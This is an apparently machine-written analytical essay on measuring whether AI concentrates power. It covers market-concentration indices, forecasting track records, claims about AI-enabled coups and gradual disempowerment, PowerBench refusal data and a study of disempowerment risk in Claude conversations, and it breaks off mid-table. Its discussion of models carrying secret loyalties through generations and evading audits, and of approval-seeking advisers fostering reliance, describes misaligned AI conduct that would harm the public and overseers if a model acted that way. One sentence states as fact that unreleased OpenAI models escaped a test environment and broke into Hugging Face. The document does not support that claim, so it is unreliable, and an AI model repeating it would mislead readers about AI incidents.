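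The two figures for model releases come from the same list of models. Grouping the models by developer gives 20 equal actors, and grouping them by country gives fewer than two, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese. Someone worried about one company controlling AI should use the grouping by developer, and someone worried about dependence on two governments should use the grouping by country.

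The country figure is also less certain than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to 5,198. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives about 4,040, still clearly higher than in 2023.

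### Concentration is not market power

Economists warn against inferring market power directly from concentration figures. Two firms that undercut each other may earn almost no profit, while ten firms that secretly agree on prices can charge as much as a monopolist. *Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2019 article in which Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton criticise the old habit of inferring market power from concentration and call for studies of particular industries. Carl Shapiro's point that a firm may win market share by being more efficient leads to the same advice.

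Measured concentration also depends on how narrowly a market is defined. One study that the paper cites found that the median HHI in narrowly defined American product markets fell between 1994 and 2019, a period in which other researchers found rising concentration across whole industries. The paper argues that its own markets are narrow by nature, because a chipmaker that needs an extreme-ultraviolet machine cannot use anything else. This argument is convincing for lithography and packaging but less so for models, since customers can often switch from one to another.

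A more direct measure of market power is the markup, the amount by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. But markups would miss some of the most important power in AI. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip only about 0.1% more expensive. A supplier in that position has little power to enrich itself but a great deal of power to stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. An indicator based on prices inside the chip industry might barely have moved, while a record of refusals to supply would have shown both events.

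Market shares can also hide dependence. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni et al., 2026) gives the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may be the same, but the remaining partner has gained power over it. The paper reviews six families of methods for measuring power in networks, one of which is concentration measures. Another family measures how often an actor's support decides the outcome. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes and a decision needs a majority, any two of them can win, so the one with 2% is decisive as often as the others. The HHI is 4,806, close to the 5,000 for two equal owners, so it doesn't reflect the third shareholder's power.

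### From market power to political power

A company that can charge high prices or withhold supplies does not automatically influence governments. To explain how it might gain that influence, *Artificial Intelligence* draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power. Its profits pay for lobbying, and it has a market position to protect. If it wins favourable rules, they keep competitors out, which increases its profits again.

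Each step in this loop can fail, so each needs its own evidence. High profits might go to shareholders instead of lobbyists, and lobbying might not change any laws. Market power can also prompt regulators to act against a company. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, including its AI search features, because of its dominance. This status allows the authority to impose stricter rules on the company.

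The concentration figures from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cannot test Zingales's loop, because they cover only ties between companies and leave out regulation. The full dataset does include governments, and it places American federal agencies and the armed forces among the most downstream actors, meaning that they mainly buy from others. This shows that the government depends on AI suppliers, but large customers also have bargaining power, and governments write the laws under which the suppliers operate. A pairwise design like the AI Power Disparity Index suits this relationship better than a market share does, since it would record each side's power over the other. The supply-chain data could fill in some of the index's entries on the means of power, but not on its degree, which would still require estimating what each side would have done otherwise.

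Countries that control a chokepoint can turn that control into power more directly. China, for example, did not need to lobby anyone to restrict gallium exports. The economist Albert Hirschman described the underlying mechanism in 1945, in which a large state encourages smaller partners to depend on its trade and then exploits that dependence.

### Evidence that power is spreading

*The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that industrial concentration is built into the way AI develops. Better models require more compute and data, success pays for more of both, and early leaders stay ahead. Moggi also defines present-day AI as a concentrated technological regime, so the conclusion is hard to refute if a reader takes the definition as evidence. The mechanism can be tested, however, because if it operates among model developers, the leading few should produce a growing share of frontier models.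 The HHI for developers has stayed near 500, even as the number of frontier models released each year rose from 30 in 2022 to 164 in 2025. Moggi could reply that the mechanism works mainly through infrastructure, where Epoch AI's figures on compute ownership support the argument.

The most common evidence against concentration is open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, and American models about 33%. OpenRouter's users mostly want to choose among many models, so open models may be less popular elsewhere. Still, these users mostly chose not to use the leading closed models, which were also available to them.

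Mozilla's 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months is harder to interpret. Researchers can calculate such a lag by counting the months between a closed model first reaching some test score and an open model matching it. If the lag shrinks, organisations without a frontier model wait less time for an equivalent. But the gap in capability can grow even when the lag stays constant. Suppose the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every six months. Open models four months behind could then handle tasks 63% as long. If progress speeds up and the length doubles every three months, the same lag leaves them with tasks only 40% as long.

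A lag based on public releases also leaves out models that companies are still using internally. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The public could not measure those models' abilities until after the break-in. The lag measures access to trained weights but not to the hardware needed to run them. A university may be able to download an open model four months after its closed equivalent appears but lack the chips to run it for more than a few users. An observer who uses the lag as evidence that power is spreading should also record who has the compute to run the models.

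## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers who measure power in AI, like those who measure fragile states or declining democracies, have to choose indicators, decide how much each one counts, and find something independent to check the result against.

| Case | Choice of indicators | Weights | Checked against | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force instability model | Kept the four variables that most improved forecasts | Regression on past crises | Later crises | Caught 18 of 21 crises in 1995–2004, with 233 false alarms; weaker afterwards |
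| Fragile States Index | Judgement, from a fieldwork framework | Equal | The publisher's own review | No published score against later crises |
| OECD fragility framework | Judgement, using public data | Correlations among the indicators | Outsiders can request the code and data | Makes no forecasts |
| V-Dem democracy indices | Theories of democracy | Half adding, half multiplying | Countable facts and tests of rater bias | Direction of recent change partly confirmed, size disputed |
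| V-Dem regime forecast | Algorithms working on over 400 variables | Average of three models | Later years, in simulation | AUC 0.85; no published score for 2022–2023 |
| Bright Line Watch expert forecasts | Organisers write the questions | Median, corrected for pessimism | Events | Brier score 0.17, or 0.10 after a correction fitted to the same events |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Dahl's theory and a planned expert panel | Undecided | Nothing yet | No scores |
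| AI Pluralism Index | Judgement about good governance | Equal | Agreement between coders, and other indices | Pilot only |
| Market concentration in AI | Whichever shares researchers can obtain | Squared shares | Varies by source | Makes no forecasts |

The failures in the last column depend on how each measure was tested. The task force's model has the most visible failures because its builders made forecasts that other researchers could score. The Fragile States Index has no comparable failures on record because the studies its publisher lists include no comparable test. The lack of a test record is a reason for less confidence in a measure, and every measure of power in AI starts without such a record.

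### Descriptions, rankings and forecasts

Holding every case to the task force's standard would be unfair. The Fund for Peace describes the indicators in its Fragile States Index as a snapshot of a country's condition. Such a description should be tested by whether other people applying the same rules get the same reading, and whether independent sources agree with it. Mushkani runs both tests on the AI Pluralism Index, by measuring agreement between coders and comparing the scores with other indices, and also varies the assumptions. Outsiders can't check whether they would get the same readings as the Fragile States Index, because the Fund for Peace keeps part of its method secret.

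A ranking has to be tested against later events. It succeeds if the countries near the top have more crises than those near the bottom, even if nobody can say how likely each crisis was. A forecast must also get the probabilities right and be more accurate than always predicting the base rate. The Bright Line Watch experts would have done well on the ranking test but badly on the forecasting test.

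An index's purpose can also interfere with measurement. Mushkani wants the AI Pluralism Index to steer companies towards consulting the people their systems affect. If it succeeds, scores will rise partly because companies are responding to the index. That would be good for the people affected, but it would make the scores harder to use as a neutral record of where power is going.

### Thousands of country-years, a handful of companies

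Goldstone and colleagues estimated seven coefficients from about 7,500 country-years and 117 usable crises, or about 17 crises per coefficient. Researchers studying extreme concentration of power through AI have no cases. Their clearest series on computing capacity follows only five companies over about two years, and when one company's share rises, another's falls.

There is too little data to choose indicators for AI by testing which ones predicted past outcomes, so researchers have to choose them by judgement, as the Fund for Peace did. That is a weakness in an index of state fragility, because the task force had shown that past crises could guide the choice. For AI there is no alternative yet, so the safeguards have to come mainly from predictions made in advance.

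Because there are few years of data, each year also has to test many predictions. Suppose supporters of a theory make ten yes-or-no predictions, and someone without the theory would have a 50% chance of getting each one right. To pass the usual 5% significance test, the supporters need at least nine correct. If the theory gives them a 70% chance of getting each one right, they will pass only 15% of the time. With 40 predictions they need 26 correct, which they would reach about 80% of the time.

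The Metaculus tournament on American democracy has a similar shortage because it covers one country and two short periods. Its organisers dealt with this by asking 39 questions. However, the calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, and ten questions about the same chipmaker may amount to only two or three separate tests.

### How the measures failed

Some indicators partly measure the outcome they are meant to predict. Factionalism, the task force's strongest predictor, partly records political violence, and the Fragile States Index includes battle deaths in its security score. Coders who know the outcome can also introduce this overlap, as may have happened when the Center for Systemic Peace revised its Polity scores already knowing which countries had collapsed.

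Bowlsby and colleagues found that the task force's model did worse after 2004. Goldstone and colleagues had earlier tested the model on sub-Saharan Africa alone and seen no sign of this problem. It classified about 85% of cases correctly there, slightly more than it did worldwide. A model can therefore work well in different places and still fail in a different period.

Warnings also become less reliable when the event becomes rarer. The task force counted 28 new crises in 1985–1994 and 17 in 1995–2003. Suppose a model catches 86% of crises and flags 19% of calm countries, roughly the rates in its best decade. If the base rate halves from 1.7% to 0.85%, the share of warnings that come true falls from about 7% to less than 4%, even though the predictors are as good as before.

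Raters or forecasters can lean one way. Bright Line Watch's experts expected far more bad events than happened. It is less clear whether such pessimism also distorts their ratings of American democracy. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, found no signs of bias in 19 waves of the project's surveys. But Little reports that the average expert rated American democracy at 65 out of 100, while experts whose forecasts leaned neither way gave it 70.

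The two findings are compatible if the bias is steady. Raters who always score a country five points too low still get the trend right, but they will put the country below a fixed threshold too soon. The neutral experts may also differ from the others in what they know, so the five points are only a rough estimate of the bias.

Vague questions probably make the problem worse. Marquardt and colleagues compared experts' views of global democracy with changes in their ratings of their own countries. The rating changes of the most pessimistic and most optimistic experts differed by 0.05 of the scale across all of V-Dem's expert-rated items, and by 0.12 on the eight items the researchers judged most open to bias. The second estimate is imprecise, and it is larger partly because many of the other items have little to do with democracy.

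**Rare events produce many false alarms.** About 11% of the countries in the task force model's top tenth had a crisis in the year being forecast. An annual risk of 11% adds up to 44% over five years and 69% over ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimated similar figures by another method, with almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth having a crisis within five years and nearly 70% within ten. Many of the false alarms were therefore warnings that came early. Such warnings are useful to someone planning a ten-year aid programme, but much less so to someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy this year. A longer window also makes any forecaster look better, because the base rate rises from 1.7% over one year to about 16% over ten.

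The choice of weights or formula can decide an index's result. Users of the Fragile States Index can move a country with uneven scores from "Stable" to "Alert" by changing the weights. V-Dem's choice of formula hardly affects how countries rank, but its formula more than doubled the measured American decline compared with a plain average. Claims about AI and power are mostly about change, so people building indicators can't assume that a formula is harmless because it barely changes the rankings. The choice of concentration measure matters too, because the Gini coefficient and the HHI can move in opposite directions on the same data.

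Three of the four predictors in the task force's model have lapsed: the Polity scores, the measure of discrimination, and the count of neighbours in conflict, which relied on a dataset that the Center for Systemic Peace lists as ending in 2018. The list of instability events ends in the same year. Anyone who wanted to run the model for 2026 would have to rebuild those three predictors and would have no official list of crises to check its predictions against.

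Forecasters can also disagree about what has already happened. Metaculus annulled a question about the government approving large mergers after payments linked to the president, because the wording misstated the roles of the two agencies involved and answering it required information that was not public. Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus forecasts with the median of three AI forecasters. The correlation was 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could yet have happened, but only 0.30 for 2025–2026. Much of the disagreement about 2025–2026 was over whether past events already met the written rules.

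### Rules for an AI indicator set

Each failure suggests a precaution:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | Record the outcome from a source that shares no data or coders with the indicators |
| Predictors that stop working | Score each period separately and publish the bad ones |
| Leaning raters | Report counts and ratings separately, recruit raters who expect different results, and score some of their forecasts |
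| False alarms | Score every forecast, and publish the base rate and the time window with it |
| Decisive weights | Publish every component separately, and show any total under several weightings |
| Series that stop | Name a replacement for each source and collect both for a while before switching |
| Disputed answers | Fix thresholds and rules for settling each question in advance, and try them on past years first |

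Scoring raters' forecasts is useful because there is no correct answer to check their ratings against. An expert who says that an AI company has great influence over a government can't easily be proved wrong. If the same expert also predicts how many contracts the company will win next year, the result gives some idea of which way the expert is biased. An expert can be a poor forecaster and a good judge of the present, so a bad score is a reason to check the ratings more closely, not to discard them.

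Scoring every forecast also guards against success stories assembled afterwards, such as the warning signs that analysts found in Tunisia and Haiti.

### Rules that conflict

The definition of an outcome should stay fixed until the deadline so that the test is fair, but predictors can be updated because their relationship to the outcome can shift over time. If the outcome is the share of computing capacity held by the largest owners, changing its definition would let forecasters who were losing change the test. V-Dem retrains its regime model each year, and an AI forecaster could do the same, provided that each forecast is scored under the version used to make it. The old version should keep running beside the new one for a few years, so that readers can see whether the change improved the forecasts or only ended a run of poor ones.

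Setting thresholds in advance is harder when there is little past data. The five largest owners' share of AI computing capacity has been rising, but nobody knows how much such a share normally moves, or how much of the movement is due to estimation error. A threshold one point above today's figure could be crossed by chance, while one 20 points above it might be out of reach in the time allowed. People building indicators could wait for more data, but even a year is a long time in AI. It seems better to set thresholds now and leave a band between them in which the result counts for neither side. The drawback of starting early is that a wide band will leave many results undecided.

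Asking many questions also makes the series harder to maintain, because forty questions need reliable sources, and any source can run out of money or close its data. Drawing them all from one well-maintained dataset is easier, but a single decision by its owner could end the project. Baron and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the choice of evidence, since expert judgements are more open to bias and countable facts can miss what is hard to measure. A smaller set that combines judgements with countable facts and draws on several unrelated sources would probably last longer than a large one, though it would take more years to separate skill from luck.

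Publishing every component helps outsiders check the results, but it also shows companies how to improve their scores. Keeping the formula secret would make this harder, but both sides would then have to trust whoever runs the index. When the two sides disagree this much, openness matters more. The index's builders can limit gaming by favouring quantities that are expensive to change. A company can easily publish an advisory board's minutes, but giving up a tenth of its chips would be expensive.

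## Turning claims about AI and power into predictions that can fail

Setting thresholds in advance only helps if both sides agree on what is being tested. People who write about AI and power usually describe a mechanism, such as falling wages or obedient robots, without saying which observations would count against it, so a tester has to work that out before setting any thresholds.

### How AI might concentrate power

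Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike, so anyone who wants to seize a state needs many of them to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could obey a single leader.
- The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve that person, and each generation of systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next.
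- A few executives or officials could have sole use of AI that outperforms human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

All three require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. The first two also require governments and armies to deploy AI in important roles. Davidson and colleagues note that many researchers and industry leaders think such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, or by 2030 or 2035.

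They also expect fewer projects to compete at the frontier, because training costs are rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. But they consider coups a serious risk even if several companies stay equally capable. Growth in the number of leading developers would therefore disprove their forecast of fewer projects but only weaken their argument about coups.

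Other claims concern income. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century. If AI replaces their labour, most of that income will go elsewhere, and households will lose spending power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. The owners of AI systems would be the obvious beneficiaries.

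Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is broader. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that need, and votes and purchases carry less weight as well.
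4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on lobbying.
5. Eventually people can no longer influence the outcomes that matter to them, although nobody planned this.

As a precedent they cite states that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and can afford to ignore them.

In this scenario, power may pass to AI systems rather than to a few people, so an indicator that counts only human owners could miss it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and companies. Anyone who adopts this idea must decide in advance whether an AI system's gains in power count as concentration.

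### Why it might not

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman described parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

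*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the models are not a natural monopoly. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim at some point to the best model. Prices also fell. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable successor it released in August 2025.

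Goldstein and Salib's central argument is that companies close behind the leaders can catch up for much less money. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why this will probably continue "indefinitely". Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability, and capability rises so slowly with computing power that a much smaller training run produces a model nearly as good. They also doubt that a large user base protects the leaders, because progress now depends more on well-designed virtual environments in which models practise than on data from users.

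Their argument covers only general-purpose models, so the heavy concentration among chip suppliers doesn't contradict it. In the future they sketch, AI companies compete fiercely, earn thin margins and even reduce wealth inequality, but are still "immensely powerful". Evidence of competition would not show that these companies lack power.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that AI will not diffuse if a handful of companies control the bottlenecks. Wide adoption of AI while a few companies still controlled those bottlenecks would count against this claim.

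Another reply, from *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. A further reply is that AI merely accompanies political trends that have other causes. Davidson concedes part of this in a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, where he says that even before AI was a factor, people worried about elected leaders who remove checks on their own power, as in Hungary and Venezuela.

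### How far an observation should move a belief

Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. An indicator has a 60% chance of appearing by a certain date if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if the rival explanation is true. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, the claim is true in 20, and the indicator appears in 12 of those. The rival is true in the other 80, and the indicator appears in 24 of those. If the indicator appears, the analyst is in one of these 36 worlds. The claim is true in 12 of them, so its probability rises from 20% to about 33%.

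The ratio of the two chances, here 2 to 1, is called the likelihood ratio. When the chances are equal, the observation is not evidence either way, however striking it looks.

| Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

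The third row describes a condition that is almost always present if the claim is true but is often present even if it is false. Finding it therefore adds little support, but its absence nearly rules the claim out. The fourth row describes a rare event that would be strong evidence for the claim, though its absence is only weak evidence against it.

A second indicator with the same chances as the first would raise the belief from 33% to 50%, but only if the two are independent.

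There are no past cases from which to calculate the 60% and 30%, so each side has to estimate them and write the estimates down before the result arrives. If a believer and a sceptic both start with a 20% belief in the claim and accept the 60%, they may still differ on how likely the observation is under the rival hypothesis. If the believer puts that chance at 20% and the sceptic puts it at 50%, the observation moves the believer from 20% to 43% and the sceptic from 20% to 23%. They would still disagree, but both would know that the difference comes from their estimates for the rival hypothesis.

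### Evidence that both sides expect

Rising spending on AI doesn't help decide between competing views of AI and power, because it is consistent with each of them. Davidson and colleagues expect it because training keeps getting more expensive, and Goldstein and Salib expect it because competitors keep trying to overtake one another. Someone who blames political decline on other causes also has no reason to doubt that spending will rise.

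Falling costs are not in themselves evidence for diffusion, because both sides already assume them, at almost the same rate. Davidson and colleagues write that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. Goldstein and Salib say training costs halve every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, copying a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $590 million six months later and $350 million after a year. Fast following is therefore cheap only if customers accept a slightly worse model or if methods improve faster than these estimates.

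The two sides differ on how long followers take to match the leaders. Goldstein and Salib say about six months, whereas Davidson and colleagues say less well-funded groups often need one to two years. Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag for open models favours the shorter figure.

Stock prices are harder to judge. A panellist in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* called the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, "fairly conclusive" evidence of centralisation. A high share means that a few companies account for much of the market's value. But investors would also bid up large AI companies' stock if they expected the huge revenues in Goldstein and Salib's competitive scenario. The likelihood ratio is probably above 1, but not by enough to be conclusive.

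Economic growth and regular elections are also weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy while people's share of it shrinks, and think elections may continue after they have stopped mattering much. A better test is whether voters still get what they vote for when AI companies or government departments oppose it.

### Predictions and deadlines

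| Claim | Supporters should expect | Evidence against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes coups easier | Armies and ministries replace people with AI that answers to one office; fewer people can use the best models | Officers and officials keep a working veto; outsiders can use and audit the best models | 2030 to 2035 |
| Frontier projects become fewer | Mergers, withdrawals and a growing gap behind the leader | New companies reach the frontier, and the lead keeps changing hands | End of 2030 |
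| Income moves from workers to a few owners | Labour's share falls well below 60%, and ownership of AI companies stays narrow | Labour's share holds as AI takes over much paid work, or ownership spreads | 2035 |
| Human influence erodes | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and policy follows voters less closely | Voters win and enforce limits on AI where automation has gone furthest | Five years after a set level of automation |
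| Capability diffuses | Followers stay about six months behind, at a fraction of the cost | The delay grows beyond a year, or one company leads for years | Every year |
| Politics has other causes | Checks on leaders weaken just as fast where governments use little AI | They weaken faster after governments adopt AI, and faster than in similar countries without it | Every year |

The first deadline comes from the range that Davidson and colleagues cite. The others are proposals, and the researchers who made the claims might prefer different ones. Vipra and Korinek wrote of a "tendency" towards monopoly without a deadline, so three years of competition count only mildly against their claim.

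The forecast of fewer frontier projects is useful because it comes with evidence against it. In a dataset from Epoch AI, the models that cost the most to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty after that. Davidson and colleagues also mention that cheap catch-up, theft of model weights and growing profits could increase the number of projects, but they consider these forces weaker than the ones reducing it. If the number kept rising, that would show they had weighed the forces wrongly.

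A fall in labour's share would not by itself answer the question about income. If millions of households owned the AI companies through pension funds, profits would replace wages without concentrating wealth. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, customers would also receive much of the gain through lower prices, because margins would be thin. Testing the prediction therefore requires data on who owns the companies as well as on wages.

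Gradual disempowerment has no natural deadline, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled for a decade, the claim would be untested rather than false. Setting the deadline a fixed number of years after AI does, say, a fifth of paid work solves this problem, but only if that share is measured in tasks. If it were measured in wages, a fall in wages would both start the countdown and count as the predicted result.

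Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several things, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these are still unmeasured. Legislation can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would need to be compared with legislation in countries that use little AI to draft laws. Unsupervised spending is a better indicator because it shows whether people have handed over a decision.

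### A coup that gives no warning

Outcome indicators work badly for sudden events. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how military coups succeed. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that the coup has already won. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and rely on nobody daring to object. This can work even if most of the army privately prefers the old government. Davidson thinks the same logic could apply to military AI, where controlling 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

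Ratings of courts and parliaments might hardly change before an AI-enabled coup, and an analyst who waits to see whether one happens learns almost nothing until it is too late to act. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of such a coup each year if Davidson and colleagues are right, and no chance otherwise. Even if they were right, there would be an 82% chance of ten years without a coup, so an analyst who began 20% confident in their claim would still be 17% confident after those ten years.

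The conditions for a coup take longer to develop than the coup itself, and some are visible. Observers can check whether an army's AI systems come from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, or from one. They can also read the rules for what a system should do when a leader's order conflicts with the law. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues' report, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no instruction about which comes first. A government that bought such robots would have met one of the conditions for a coup, whatever its intentions.

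Exclusive access is harder to see from outside, because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. As with the lag of open models, a given delay matters more when progress is faster. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates AI research will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. An indicator should therefore record both how long the public waits and how much better the internal model is.

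Secret loyalties are the hardest condition to test, since a model with a well-hidden loyalty looks the same as a model with none. A clean audit is informative only if the auditors would probably have found a loyalty had there been one. If auditors catch 80% of hidden loyalties, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of one from 20% to about 5%. If they catch 10%, it falls only to about 18%. Developers could measure the catch rate by planting loyalties in test models and asking auditors to find them, although a determined insider might hide a loyalty better.

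These conditions could change quickly. Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny during wars and other emergencies, when governments may rush systems into service. Even a good yearly index could miss the whole change, so these indicators would need much more frequent updates.

### Do AI models help people take power?

If outcomes come too late, researchers can try to measure the steps that lead to them. One possible step is that AI models help people gain power over others. *PowerBench* tests how often models refuse to give this help.

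Its researchers wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power, set in places such as offices, markets and governments. In a third of them the user gains power without taking it from anyone, in another third someone else loses power without the user gaining any, and in the rest the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 control requests shift nobody's power but involve things that models often decline, such as dark fiction or an account of how a scam works. The researchers sent each request once to 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese. Another AI model judged whether each answer gave any significant help. It agreed with the majority of human labels on 88% of the 60 answers that people also labelled.

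| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| User gains power, nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power, user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two types of power-shifting request, so they do seem to distinguish between gaining power and taking it. But they helped with nearly three in five attempts to take power from a whole society. Average refusal ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the strictest, and a user who is refused can try another model.

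Whether AI concentrates power depends more on whom models help than on how much they help. If models helped dominant users more than newcomers, they would reinforce existing power. The researchers found no such tendency. Across all the power-shifting requests, refusals rose slightly with the user's standing, although the effect was too weak to detect within any one type of request. They also found that models refused users who said they were AI agents more often than they refused human users, and were somewhat more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. The raw refusal rates for the two sides of the US–China divide differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

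The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show that power shifted. They measured only the first answer to a single message, switched off the models' reasoning, and left out requests that involved illegal or harmful means. A user who persisted, or who asked for help with such means, might get quite different answers. The test also covers models with their usual safeguards, while Davidson and colleagues worry most about insiders, who may be able to avoid them. Employees of AI companies already use versions with few safeguards, and an executive plotting a coup could demand one.

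A widening gap between the help that models give dominant users and the help they give newcomers would be better evidence of concentration than a general fall in refusals. A general fall would be poor evidence because a model that helps everyone compete for power could leave the distribution of power unchanged. Someone who expects concentration could predict that the gap will widen in the next generation of models and use *PowerBench* to check.

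### Do conversations with Claude weaken people's control?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied another possible step, in which people hand their judgement over to an AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level.

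The most common severe rating was for risk of false beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to mention it.

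The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by rating over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. Moderate and severe risks became more common, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have complained less about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would raise the share of everything else. Conversations rated as risky received more positive feedback than average, so a company that trained its models on user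 approval alone might make the problem worse.

A rise in these rates would still be weak evidence of who holds power in society. The researchers define empowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, so a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. The rate could therefore rise while power spread to more people, or stay flat while a small group took over a government. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through competition. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if their work reflected their own values less, important work would gradually drift away from what people want. Testing this would require data on the work itself.

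Looking at conversations one at a time also hides changes that are small in each conversation but add up. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser grows with use. In a simplified version, each conversation closes 5% of the gap between the person's current reliance and complete reliance. Starting from zero, the person follows the adviser in 5% of decisions after one conversation, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. If reliance also fades by 5% between conversations, it levels off at 50%.

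Oberman also shows that a short test can miss the problem. In one example, an adviser that seeks the user's approval has no reason to build up reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. An evaluator who tested it only in the shorter sessions would wrongly conclude that it was safe. The model is purely theoretical, and real people may notice and resist. Researchers could test this by following the same volunteers for a year and recording how often they overrule the advice.

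## An indicator set with thresholds, controls and scoring

AI concentrates power only if a few actors gain capability that others lack, others come to depend on them, the institutions that could restrain them fail to do so, and the gains go to those few actors. For example, five companies could own most of the world's AI chips and still earn thin margins under strict laws. A useful set of indicators therefore covers all four conditions.

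The eleven indicators below are a proposal. No organisation has adopted them, and people on either side of the debate may prefer others.

### Eleven indicators

| Indicator | Unit | Source | Updated | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds capability** | | | | |
| Compute owned | Five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute | Epoch AI | Quarterly | 71% (end of 2025) |
| Compute used | Five leading developers' share of the same total | Epoch AI | Yearly | Under 40% (end of 2025) |
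| Head start | Months that developers have had better models than the public | Company reports | Quarterly | Six weeks to six months in known cases |
| Open-weight lag | Months behind closed models on cyber tests | Epoch AI | With major releases | 6 to 7 (October 2026) |
| **Who depends on whom** | | | | |
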